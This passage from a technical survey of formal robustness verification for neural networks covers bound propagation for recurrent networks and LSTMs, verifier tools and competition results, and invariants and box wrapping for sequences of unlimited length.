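where mᵢ is the correct label's score minus the score of label i. The program then bounds the single number S instead of each mᵢ separately, so interval plus backward costs only a constant multiple of an ordinary run. They call this loss fusion and prove that, for the same inner ranges, the fused bound is never looser. If the program bounds each mᵢ separately, the worst cases may belong to different inputs, and adding them up treats them as if they occurred together.

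### DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt in 2020

The main vision experiment compared training with interval plus backward and loss fusion against training with boxes on four architectures. These were a plain convolutional network with seven layers; DenseNet, which has layers that take the outputs of all earlier layers in their block as input; WideResNet, a residual network with many channels; and ResNeXt, whose blocks have many parallel branches. Pixels could change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

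| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 proved | Proved, boxes | Tiny ImageNet proved | Proved, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 46.29% | 33.38% | 30.44% | 12.69% | 12.04% |
| DenseNet | 43.97% | 32.43% | 30.41% | 14.56% | 13.13% |
| WideResNet | 46.11% | 32.23% | 29.96% | 15.86% | 14.85% |
| ResNeXt | 46.15% | 31.75% | 29.59% | 13.05% | 12.30% |

The linear bounds helped in every case, by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about one on Tiny ImageNet. The plain network had the highest proved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but all three of the more complicated architectures did better than it on Tiny ImageNet. A WideResNet for small ImageNet pictures with 1,000 classes reached 16.23% accuracy and 8.73% proved accuracy, again for changes of 1/255.

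Loss fusion made the larger experiments possible. Without it, DenseNet and WideResNet ran out of memory when trained on CIFAR-10 with four GPUs, and all four networks ran out of memory on Tiny ImageNet. Training DenseNet and WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with loss fusion took about four times as long as ordinary training.

These accuracies are out of date. The 2026 convolutional network from Ladner and colleagues is about 11 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the plain network above, but its share of proofs is only about two points higher.

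### Luna, a second implementation

auto_LiRPA is written in Python, which makes it awkward to call from verifiers in other languages. Luna, which LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduced in March 2026, implements the method in about 20,000 lines of C++. It offers boxes, CROWN and α-CROWN on general graphs.

The algorithm that Xu and colleagues published has a counter for waiting successors, although LeCates and Wu list this counter among the features that set Luna apart from auto_LiRPA. A reverse topological order by definition puts each node after all its successors, so using a fixed one could not process a node too early, as LeCates and Wu argue it could.

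Luna differs more clearly in how it stores constants. Xu and colleagues' algorithm adds them to one running total, whereas Luna passes them back along the graph with the coefficients. When an operation has several inputs, Luna attaches the constant to only one of them, because copies sent along every path would be added together where the paths meet again. With two paths, a constant of +3 would count as +6, which could make a lower bound false.

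While optimising slopes, Luna keeps the tightest version of each inner range found so far. The optimiser targets only the final bound, so it may widen an inner range when that helps at the moment. This makes more units unstable and can loosen later bounds. Luna still computes gradients from the newly calculated range, so the slopes behind it can recover.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna and auto_LiRPA on 2,004 properties from 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks of the 2025 competition, with 20 rounds of slope optimisation and a 300-second limit. On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 analyses and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five benchmarks, the same on four and very slightly looser on two. Most of the gap in finished analyses came from residual networks for CIFAR-100, where Luna finished 170 of 200 and auto_LiRPA finished 100.

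On a GPU, auto_LiRPA and Luna both finished every analysis, and Luna was about 1.5 to 4 times faster. Part of the difference is probably start-up time. For a sentence classifier with only 4,000 parameters, auto_LiRPA took 5.1 seconds per property on a CPU and Luna took 0.5 seconds, but the calculation itself should take a small fraction of a second for a network that small.

Luna supports fewer operations than auto_LiRPA. Its operations include convolutions, additions, ReLU and sigmoid, but not tanh or the product of two uncertain values, so it can't yet analyse gated recurrent cells or attention.

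### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN, which gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, won both tracks of VNN-COMP 2026. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive points in proportion, so the maximum was 2,400 in the regular track and 600 in the extended track.

| Tool | Regular track | Extended track |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 |
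| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 |

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 properties, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. SuperSimple, which uses the same library without branch-and-bound, proved 544. It also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks, so branch-and-bound explains only part of the difference.

Ladner and colleagues describe the networks in 26 of the competition's 30 benchmarks. These are fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, some Transformers for images, and a few networks with less common operations such as sine and cosine. None of them is a recurrent or graph network. The four benchmarks without a description are all in the extended track, and two of them have names that refer to ACAS Xu, a family of small feed-forward networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

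Benchmark designers also adapt networks to what verifiers can handle. One benchmark comes from a database system that uses a tree of small networks, in which one network selects the next. Verifiers handle this selection step badly or not at all, so the designers trained a single larger network instead. The benchmark for image Transformers uses models with only two or three layers and replaces layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which is affine after training. Good results in the competition are therefore not evidence that tools can verify these architectures in their usual form.

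Tumlin and colleagues compare the coverage of 16 verification tools in a table in their paper on NNV3. Fourteen support feed-forward networks and 12 support convolutional networks, one of them only partly. Three support recurrent networks and three support graph networks, again with one partial case. NNV3 is the only tool that supports both. They compiled the table to present NNV3, their own tool, which has a tick in every row.

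The ticks do not measure precision, and a method without a tick may still be suitable. For example, message passing on a fixed input graph often consists of affine operations and ReLUs, and the backward pass can handle such a network once someone writes it out in those operations. The table has no row for Transformers, which NNV3 does not yet support.

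## A recurrent network unrolled over a fixed number of steps

The state that a recurrent cell passes from step k to the next is the hidden state hₖ. The element it reads at step k is the frame xₖ, which may be a word, a slice of a sound recording or a strip of an image. The simplest kind of recurrent network, known as a vanilla network, computes

hₖ = φ(Uhₖ₋₁ + Wxₖ + b),

where φ is usually ReLU or tanh. After T steps it outputs y = Vh_T + c.

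Unrolling the network, with one copy of the cell for each step, gives a feed-forward network that takes new inputs at every layer and has the same weights in each. Reusing the state loses dependencies, because every unit in copy k takes all of hₖ₋₁ as input, but reusing the weights does not, because they are constants.

### The output bound for two steps

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extends CROWN's linear bounds to recurrent networks. Its derivation for two steps starts from the output and works back. Let V be a single row, so y is one number, and write zₖ = Uhₖ₋₁ + Wxₖ + b for the input of φ at step k. Suppose we already have a range for every entry of z₁ and z₂, and therefore an upper and a lower line for every unit.

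For an upper bound on y, CROWN's sign rule chooses one of the two lines for each unit. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix of the chosen slopes at step k, and tₖ the vector of the chosen intercepts. Replacing φ at step 2 gives

y ≤ VD₂z₂ + Vt₂ + c.

Write C₂ = VD₂ and insert the definition of z₂:

y ≤ C₂Uh₁ + C₂Wx₂ + C₂b + Vt₂ + c.

The frame x₂ is an input, so its term is finished. The state h₁ is not, so we treat it in the same way, with C₂U as its row of coefficients. With C₁ = C₂UD₁ this gives

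y ≤ C₁Uh₀ + C₁Wx₁ + C₂Wx₂ + (C₁ + C₂)b + C₂Ut₁ + Vt₂ + c.

The starting state h₀ is a constant, and only the two frames can still vary. If every entry of each frame may move by at most ε, the maximum of the right-hand side is its value at the original frames plus

ε‖C₁W‖₁ + ε‖C₂W‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a row. A sequence of T steps has T such terms, one for each frame.

Because the terms are separate, the same formula covers other kinds of attack. If only one frame can change, we keep its term and drop the others. For a sentence, each word has its own term, and if an attacker may replace at most δ words, the worst case is the δ replacements that raise the bound most. Xu and colleagues compute this by dynamic programming, going word by word and recording the best result for each number of replacements so far.

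### How an early error reaches the output

A one-unit cell is enough to follow an error through the steps. Let hₖ = ReLU(2hₖ₋₁ + xₖ) with h₀ = 0, let every frame xₖ range over [−1, 1], and let y = h₂.

1. z₁ = x₁ lies in [−1, 1], so the chord gives h₁ ≤ ½x₁ + ½.
2. z₂ = 2h₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 3], so h₂ ≤ ¾z₂ + ¾.
3. Substituting, y ≤ 1.5h₁ + ¾x₂ + ¾ ≤ ¾x₁ + ¾x₂ + 1.5.

The maximum of this bound is 3, which is exact because all the weights are positive and the same input maximizes every unit. The bound is loose elsewhere in the region. If both frames are 0, for example, the network returns 0 but the bound is 1.5. At that input, the chord at step 1 is ½ too high. Step 2 multiplies this error by the recurrent weight, 2, and by the slope of its own chord, ¾, which gives ¾. The chord at step 2 then adds another ¾. Such errors widen the final bound when a network subtracts one quantity from another,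 for instance to compare two scores.

In general, an error at step k passes through U and the slopes at every later step before it reaches the output. The same happens in any deep network, but here U is the same at each step, so any amplification compounds. At the all-zero input, the bound in the example is 0.5 after one step, 1.5 after two, 3.5 after three and 511.5 after ten. With a recurrent weight of ½ instead of 2, the bound is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after the first three steps and never exceeds 1, so a long sequence doesn't by itself make the bound large. The cell with weight 2 is also sensitive, since its true output after ten steps can be anything from 0 to 1,023.

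In larger networks an early error also widens the ranges of later units, which makes their relaxations looser in turn.

The computation grows with the number of steps as it does with depth in a feed-forward network. For T steps with N units each, it is of order T²N³, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours for 1,000 images cut into four frames, and about a day when the images were cut into 14. The time therefore grew about sixfold for 3.5 times as many steps, less than the roughly twelvefold increase expected from quadratic growth.

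### The LSTM cell

Most recurrent networks in practical use have a more complicated cell. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At each step it first computes four affine functions of xₖ and hₖ₋₁, which we can call z_f, z_i, z_o and z_g. With σ for the sigmoid, and with all products taken entry by entry, the rest of the step is

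f = σ(z_f), i = σ(z_i), o = σ(z_o), g = tanh(z_g),
cₖ = f·cₖ₋₁ + i·g,
hₖ = o·tanh(cₖ).

The forget gate f controls how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate i how much of the candidate g to add, and the output gate o how much of the result to pass on. Zonotopes and linear bounds represent the affine functions and the addition exactly. The three products, σ(z_f)·cₖ₋₁, σ(z_i)·tanh(z_g) and σ(z_o)·tanh(cₖ), are difficult because each multiplies two uncertain values.

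One could enclose the sigmoid and the tanh by lines and then apply the general relaxation for products from the previous section. That stacks three approximations on top of each other. The methods below instead treat σ(x)·tanh(y) as a single function of two variables. Its graph is a surface above a rectangle of possible (x, y) pairs, so the analysis needs a plane above the surface and a plane below it:

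A₁x + B₁y + C₁ ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ A₂x + B₂y + C₂.

Lines in one variable won't do. For positive y the product rises with x, and for negative y it falls.

Even the best plane can be far from the surface σ(x)·tanh(y). When x and y both range over [−2, 2], the product is about 0.85 at (2, 2) and −0.11 at (−2, −2), which add up to about 0.73. At the other two corners, (−2, 2) and (2, −2), it is about 0.11 and −0.85, which add up to about −0.73. A plane has the same total at both pairs of opposite corners of a rectangle. An upper plane must total at least 0.73 at the first pair, so it also totals at least 0.73 at the second, where it is too high by at least 0.73 on average. The product's entire range is only 1.7 wide.

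The rectangle also doesn't capture the relationship between x and y. Both depend on the same frame and the same previous state, so many pairs in the rectangle may never occur, yet the planes must enclose the surface over all of them. Back-substitution recovers part of this relationship because the planes are written in terms of x and y, and terms from the earlier values they share can cancel.

### POPQORN: planes by gradient descent

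Ko and colleagues find each plane by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. The slopes depend on the ranges of x and y, so the program repeats this search for every product in every unit at every step. It also repeats the whole analysis in a binary search over ε to find the largest perturbation it can certify.

Their main experiment cut images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection into frames. The table gives averages for LSTMs with 32 hidden units, where the radius is the largest change allowed in any pixel:

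| Steps | Proved radius | Radius at which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The true robustness radius lies between the two columns. The frames always make up the same image, so all three rows concern the same set of altered images, though for different networks. Going from 4 to 14 steps halves the proved radius but increases the change the attack needs, so the ratio between the columns grows from 13 to 32. This suggests that the longer networks are harder to analyse rather than less robust, although an attack that works less well on long sequences would produce the same pattern.

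Ko and colleagues also certified single frames with the others fixed, and took a small radius as a sign that the network is sensitive to that frame. In a question classifier, the three most sensitive words included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location, which fits those categories. In sequences of pen strokes that draw a digit, later points had larger radii than earlier ones. Ko and colleagues explain this by the shape of the digit, since moving a point affects only the points after it.

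The pattern in the pen strokes could also come from the analysis. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in images cut into seven frames, with all the methods it tested. The paper attributes the pattern to approximation error, because error from frame 1 passes through every later step, while error from frame 7 affects only the last. A proved radius depends on both the network's sensitivity and the looseness of the bounds, so comparing radii between time steps is not a reliable way to find out which inputs matter.

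### Cert-RNN: zonotopes

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes for both vanilla recurrent networks and LSTMs. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), it improves on POPQORN because zonotopes preserve correlations between variables and the non-linear operations take less time.

A zonotope that adds one fresh noise symbol for each product encloses the surface between two parallel planes. This is the two-variable version of DeepZ's band around a ReLU. Linear bounds can tilt the upper and lower planes differently, which helps when the surface bends in several directions. In a zonotope, a symbol introduced at step 1 stays available at every later step, but the number of symbols grows with sequence length because each product in each unit adds one at every step.

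Du and colleagues also used certified bounds to identify the most sensitive word in a sentence, but the objection to comparing radii between time steps applies to that use too.

### Prover: sampling, then choosing among planes

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, builds on DeepPoly and finds a lower plane in three steps:

1. Draw 100 random points (x, y) from the rectangle.
2. Solve a small linear program for the plane that stays below the product at all these points and has the smallest total gap to it.
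3. Find the point of the whole rectangle at which the plane rises furthest above the surface, and lower the plane by that amount.

Step 3 makes the plane sound, because a plane that is below the surface at 100 sampled points may still cut through it between them. The largest violation must be calculated exactly. It occurs at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is 0, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are 0. For σ(x)·tanh(y), these conditions become polynomial equations of degree at most four, so only a few points need checking. For σ(x)·y, the largest violation cannot be in the interior, because the surface is saddle-shaped everywhere. As the number of samples grows, the plane approaches the one that minimizes the volume between it and the surface.

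The plane with the smallest volume is not always the best one for proving the property, just as DeepPoly's area rule sometimes gave the wrong ReLU slope. Prover therefore also cuts the rectangle along each diagonal and repeats the sampling in each of the four resulting triangles. This gives five candidate planes, all valid on the whole rectangle. As with the two lower bounds on a product in the previous section, Prover can take a weighted average of the planes and adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the final bound.

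Ryou and colleagues illustrate the effect on a single LSTM cell with two outputs, where they try to prove that h₂ − h₁ is positive for inputs from −1.2 to 1.2. The smallest-volume planes give a lower bound of −0.11, which is too low to prove this, while the optimised averages prove it with a lower bound of 0.01. The true minimum is about 0.10.

When only the first frame was changed on the seven-frame MNIST network, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, Prover with optimised averages took 348, and Prover with a single plane took 65. Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN in every frame. The comparison used only ten images because POPQORN was slow.

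A larger test let all pixels change by 0.01 and used the first 100 correctly classified images:

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | Proved, one plane | Proved, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% |

Widening the network did not lower the verification rate, and optimisation offset the loss from adding layers. However, going from four frames to seven lowered the rate by nearly 30 percentage points even with optimisation. Ryou and colleagues suspect that optimisation offsets the loss from added layers because they give the optimiser more weights to adjust, but added frames do that too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

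Prover also certified speech classifiers, which prior tools could not handle. A preprocessing stage squares values, takes sums and takes logarithms before passing the result to the LSTM, and Prover uses linear bounds for each of these operations. On a classifier for spoken digits, replacing the bounds for squares and logarithms with boxes reduced the share of recordings certified from 70% to 20%, for noise at −80 decibels relative to the recording. Losing dependencies during preprocessing can therefore determine whether certification succeeds. On a classifier for 35 spoken words, optimised Prover certified 75% of recordings at −110 decibels and 46% at −100.

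At −80 decibels, this noise has an amplitude one ten-thousandth of the recording's peak. The smallest step that 16-bit audio can represent is about −90 decibels for a recording that uses the full scale, so the results for 35 words concern changes smaller than that step.

### Ordinary training and training with bounds

Xu and colleagues varied both the training and the analysis of an LSTM that classifies sentence sentiment. With ordinary training, the network was 84.9% accurate. Boxes could verify that replacing one word with a synonym would not change the classification for 0.6% of the test sentences, and forward mode, with or without a backward pass, could verify this for none. After training that included box bounds, boxes verified 78.2% of the sentences, and accuracy fell only to 81.3%. Training with boxes for the inner ranges and a backward pass for the output raised the verified share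 to 79.0% at the same accuracy.

Even boxes are thus good enough for an unrolled LSTM if training has kept the ranges narrow. The failure on the ordinary network does not show that the network is fragile. Linear bounds did worse than boxes there, probably because a plane bounding σ(x)·tanh(y) over a wide rectangle leaves the interval from −1 to 1, while a box always stays within it.

The architecture matters too, since forward mode verified most sentences for the ordinarily trained Transformer. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, while the depth of an LSTM's graph grows with the length of the sentence, so errors accumulate over more steps.

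With boxes, the share of proofs for the trained LSTM is exactly the same whether one word may be replaced or six. Boxes give each word its own range of synonyms and cannot represent a limit on how many words change, so they also lose this dependency between the inputs. Linear bounds keep one term per word and can apply the limit at the end, but any inner ranges computed with boxes still allow every word to change at once.

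### Splitting by time step

Someone who has to verify a given network cannot retrain it but can split its unstable units into cases. In a recurrent network, this means choosing both a unit and a time step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start with POPQORN's bounds and split only when these fail to prove robustness.

Their program ranks the units whose input range contains 0 with a gradient-based version of SHAP, a method that scores how much each hidden value contributes to the network's output, and keeps the top five. It splits these from the earliest time step to the latest, because a tighter range at an early step tightens all the later ones. For each split, it sets the lower end of the unit's range to 0 in one branch and the upper end to 0 in the other, recomputes the ranges for all later steps, and bounds the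 output again. It certifies the sequence only if it certifies every branch. A full tree with five levels of splitting has 31 splits, which is also the program's limit.

Lin and Hong describe a two-step case with invented numbers. One unit at step 1 has the range [−0.04, 0.09], and one at step 2 has the range [−0.02, 0.05]. The correct label's score is at least 0.18, but another label's score may reach 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting only the unit at step 1 completes the proof, because the correct label's lower bound then exceeds the other label's upper bound in both branches (0.23 against 0.19 in one, and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other).

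Unlike a ReLU, a tanh or sigmoid stays curved in both branches, and 0 is not necessarily the best split point. For LSTMs, the program therefore searches for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines.

The experiments used 50 sequences per network. CIFAR-10 images were one source, cut into 8 to 32 frames, and MNIST digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen strokes were the other. For each sequence, Lin and Hong raised the radius in steps of 0.001 until the unsplit analysis failed, then tried splitting at that radius. The table adds up the results for networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden units, and gives the number of failures that splitting turned into proofs:

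| Data | Steps | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 89 of 140 | 93 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 62 of 147 | 76 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 47 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 47 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 54 of 150 | 58 of 150 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 38 of 150 | 36 of 150 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 37 of 150 | 26 of 150 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 19 of 150 | 31 of 150 |

The gain generally shrinks as sequences get longer, since the same few splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error. Width also affects the gain. On pen-stroke data with 128 hidden units, splitting resolved 17 of 200 failures for ReLU and 4 of 200 for tanh.

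For small LSTMs on MNIST, the share of failures resolved by splitting shows a similar decline after an initial rise. Splitting resolved 70 of 127 failures with one step, 112 of 176 with two, 89 of 200 with four and 42 of 200 with seven. Each additional step adds more gates to relax, and five splits cover only a few of them.

A sequence counts as rescued if its proved radius grew by at least one step of 0.001. The counts are therefore not shares of sequences proved at a fixed radius, and they don't show how much further each radius could have grown. The comparison is only with the unsplit analysis, which uses a lower line parallel to the chord for an unstable ReLU and doesn't optimise its slope. It doesn't show whether SHAP or the earliest-first order chooses better than a simpler rule would, or what splitting adds to stronger bounds, such as Prover's optimised planes.

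The analysis always took longer with splitting than without, and both versions took longer on longer sequences. Splitting added more time for tanh than for ReLU because the program has to compute new lines for a split tanh unit in each branch. The SHAP scores also took longer to compute for longer sequences, but the program computes them only once per sequence, and analyzing the branches took most of the extra time.

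The bounds on each branch might also be tightened. Lin and Hong's program narrows the range of the split unit, but it still bounds the output over the whole input region, including frames that contradict the branch's condition. The multipliers in α,β-CROWN can exclude some of these frames.

### Other work since 2025

Researchers are still looking for better enclosures of the LSTM products. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) introduces a verifier, DeepPrism, tested on image classification, speech recognition and other tasks. A truncated rectangular prism is the region above a rectangle between two planes, which form its slanted ends. A smaller prism admits fewer impossible values, but the corner calculation above limits how small it can be unless the ends are curved or the rectangle is split.

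*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses a different kind of method, based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a function can change. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most Ld. One constant can certify a radius around any input, without separate ranges for each sequence, but it must be large enough for the most sensitive part of the region it covers.

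Star sets can also track the state through the unrolled steps, although later steps carry the variables and constraints that earlier unstable ReLUs added. The NNV tool has supported recurrent networks on fixed-length sequences since version 2.0. Tumlin and colleagues extend this in NNV3 to lengths that vary within a stated range. A bounded range of lengths still gives finitely many acyclic graphs, and a graph for the longest sequence contains the states of all the shorter ones, so the composition proof applies unchanged. If the length has no upper limit, no finite unrolling covers every sequence, so unrolling alone cannot complete the proof.

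## A recurrent network running for an unlimited number of steps

An unrolled proof covers only a fixed number of steps, and the state may drift a little at each one and cross a limit just after the last. Such a proof is enough when the claim itself has a time limit, but not when it concerns a language model that may read a text of any length. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies neural controllers that must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. It unrolls the controller and the system it steers into one acyclic graph, so that linear bounds can preserve the connections between time steps.

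No algorithm can settle every claim about inputs of all lengths. Bollig proves that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network with ReLU units and a sigmoid output, reading strings over a finite alphabet, gives some string a score of at least ½. The proof uses these networks to simulate probabilistic automata, machines that move at random between finitely many states, for which the same question is undecidable. If such a string exists, a program that tries all strings in order of length will eventually find it. But no method can always find a proof when no such string exists, so any sound method will fail to prove some true claims.

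### Invariants

Let F(h, x) be the state that the cell computes from a state h and a frame x, and let X be the set of allowed frames. An invariant is a set I of states that meets two conditions:

- the starting state h₀ is in I;
- F(h, x) is in I for every h in I and every x in X.

The state then stays in I forever, by induction on the number of steps. The first condition covers step 0, and if hₜ₋₁ is in I, the second condition guarantees that hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) is in I. If the output layer gives an acceptable answer for every state in I, the claim holds for sequences of every length, and the proof uses only one copy of the cell.

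An abstract transformer can establish the second condition. Let F♯ be a sound rule for one step, and let a describe a set of states that contains h₀. If γ(F♯(a)) ⊆ γ(a), soundness gives

F(γ(a) × X) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) ⊆ γ(a),

so γ(a) is an invariant. Cousot and Cousot's treatment of program loops rests on the same idea.

For the cell hₜ = ReLU(½hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0 and frames xₜ in [−1, 1], iterating the box rule from {0} gives [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on. The upper ends approach 2 without reaching it, so none of these boxes contains the next one. A program can instead try a slightly larger box and check whether the rule maps it into itself. From [0, 2.1] the rule returns [0, 2.05], which lies inside, so [0, 2.1] is an invariant. From [0, 1.8] it returns [0, 1.9], which does not lie inside, so the check fails. If the recurrent weight is 2 instead of ½, no bounded invariant exists, because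 the states can grow without limit.

Checking whether one box contains another is easy, but the same check is much harder for zonotopes. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) introduces a variant, the CH-Zonotope, that makes both the iteration and the inclusion check efficient. Its tool, Craft, verifies networks that apply one layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. These networks repeat the layer over depth, and only the final value matters. A recurrent network's input sequence can end at any step, so its invariant must also cover the early states.

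### Bounds that grow with time

An invariant can also depend on the step number. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, start with the cell vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + xₜ), where v₀ = 0 and frames lie in [−3, 3]. They want to prove that v stays below 16 for five steps. Let m be the stored value that the cell reads at step t. The invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1):

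1. At t = 1, m is 0.
2. If m ≤ 3(t − 1), then ReLU(m + x) ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1.

After five steps v is therefore at most 15.

Their program, RnnVerify, uses a verifier for feed-forward networks to check the invariant and for the final proof. It builds a snapshot network, one copy of the cell with the stored values and the time t as extra inputs. The snapshot network has only one more node than the original, however long the sequence is. The invariant limits which stored values are possible at time t.

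To find the invariant, RnnVerify looks for slopes α and β such that α(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ β(t − 1). When a layer stores a single value, it can use binary search, loosening a bound if the verifier can't prove the invariant and tightening it if the invariant holds but doesn't prove the property. When a layer stores several values, changing one bound can invalidate the others, so RnnVerify uses an integer programming solver to choose all the slopes together.

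The method still needs a maximum number of steps for each query, and the integer program contains a copy of its conditions for every step up to that maximum. The bounds can also be loose, because they start at 0 and can only stay there or grow in proportion to time. For the cell ReLU(½hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), the smallest valid slope is 1, which allows a stored value of 19 at step 20, although the true value never reaches 2.

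Jacoby and colleagues tested six speaker recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, on 25 random inputs that stay constant over time apart from changes of up to 0.01. They checked only whether the runner-up label could overtake the correct one. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries and left the rest undecided. Out of 150 queries at each number of steps, it proved all 150 at two steps, 121 at five, 90 at ten and 87 at 20. On the network with eight stored values, the number proved fell from 25 of 25 at two steps to 5 at three steps and 2 from four steps on. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline to the linear bounds, which keep growing when the actual values mostly don't.

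RnnVerify was still much faster than a tool based on unrolling. On a smaller network, it answered a query about 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the other tool had not finished after 24 hours.

### A shrinking recurrence with a growing box

A bounded box may fail to exist even when the states stay close to 0. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with a state of two numbers, p and q. It starts at (0, 0), and at each step

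p′ = 0.6(p + q) + ½x, q′ = 0.6(q − p) + ½x,

where x lies in [−ε, ε]. In matrix form, the old state is multiplied by 0.6 times [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]. This matrix turns the state by 45° and multiplies its length by 0.6√2 ≈ 0.849. The input then adds a vector of length at most ε/√2. The length of the state therefore never exceeds

(ε/√2)(1 + 0.849 + 0.849² + …) = ε/(√2(1 − 0.6√2)) ≈ 4.67ε.

Now suppose a box bounds both p and q within [−r, r]. Then p + q and q − p both range over [−2r, 2r], so the next box has radius r′ = 1.2r + ½ε. If r starts at 0, the radius is 0.5ε, 1.1ε and 1.82ε after the first three steps, and 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) after t steps.

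| Steps | Largest true value of p | Radius of the box | Radius of a disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.51ε | 13.0ε | 3.76ε |
| 20 | 2.92ε | 93.3ε | 4.49ε |
| 50 | 3.03ε | 22,749ε | 4.67ε |

The new box includes points where p′ and q′ are both at their maximum, but no state in the old box leads to such a point. The analysis lost the same kind of dependency, between x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, in the small feed-forward network, but here the loss recurs at every step. The rotation turns the square by 45°, and the smallest upright square around the result is √2 times as wide. Since 0.849 × √2 ≈ 1.2, the box grows despite the shrinking. Researchers in interval arithmetic have known about this wrapping effect since Ramon Moore's work in the 1960s.

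No bounded box is an invariant here, because r′ is larger than r for every r, however small ε is. Rotation doesn't change a disk centered at the origin, so each step multiplies its radius by 0.849 and then the input adds at most ε/√2. The disk of radius 4.67ε is therefore an invariant.

### Exactness in time

Xie and Alanwar distinguish the precision an analysis loses within a step from the precision it loses by chaining steps. They consider recurrences of the form hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where Aₜ and uₜ range over given sets, independently of the state and of other steps. Let Rₜ be the set of all states reachable after t steps. A domain's best step returns the smallest set of the permitted shape that encloses every possible next state. A domain is exact in time if, for every t, chaining t best steps from the starting state gives the smallest permitted set that encloses Rₜ. As the first section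 showed, chaining best steps does not always give the best result for the whole chain. For these recurrences, whether it does depends on the combination of domain and recurrence, and the common architectures fall into three groups.

The first group consists of non-negative diagonal recurrences. Mamba belongs to it. It is a state-space model, a type of sequence model that reads text of any length while keeping a state of fixed size. Each number in the state, or channel, follows its own rule

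hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, with 0 ≤ aₜ < 1.

The layer computes aₜ and uₜ from its last few inputs, and neither depends on the state. Because aₜ is not negative, the largest next state comes from the largest current state. If the upper end of one box is reachable, so is the upper end of the next, and the same holds for the lower end. By induction, the boxes are exact at every time step.

In the second group, which includes the complex version of the state-space model S4D, each channel is a complex number that the layer multiplies by a fixed complex number λ. This rotates the channel by an angle θ and scales it by |λ|. A box around the channel's possible values grows by the factor |λ|(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which can exceed 1 even when |λ| is below 1, whereas a disk scales by |λ| alone. Disks are not quite exact over time, because each input adds a line segment and the disk around a segment contains extra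 points. But for any number of steps, their radius is at most π/2 times that of the smallest disk around the reachable states. If λ depends on the input, no constant bounds this ratio in all cases.

The third group is gated cells, such as the LSTM. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units, constant gates and the rotation matrix above as its recurrent weights. For inputs in [−ε, ε], the true states differ by at most about 9.3ε. The box grows as before until tanh limits it, and its final width is at least 0.94 for every ε > 0. With ε = 10⁻⁸, it takes 90 steps to reach half its final width. An LSTM always has a bounded invariant box because its outputs lie between −1 and 1, but that box may be too wide to prove anything.

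### The steady-state box of one channel

For a non-negative diagonal channel, we can calculate an invariant directly. Let h′ = ah + u, with a between a_lo and a_hi, where 0 ≤ a_lo and a_hi < 1. Write a_c and a_r for the centre and half-width of this range, u_c and u_r for those of u, and c and r for those of the state's box. If we take a_c·c + u_c as the new centre, the next state differs from it by

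(a − a_c)c + a(h − c) + (u − u_c).

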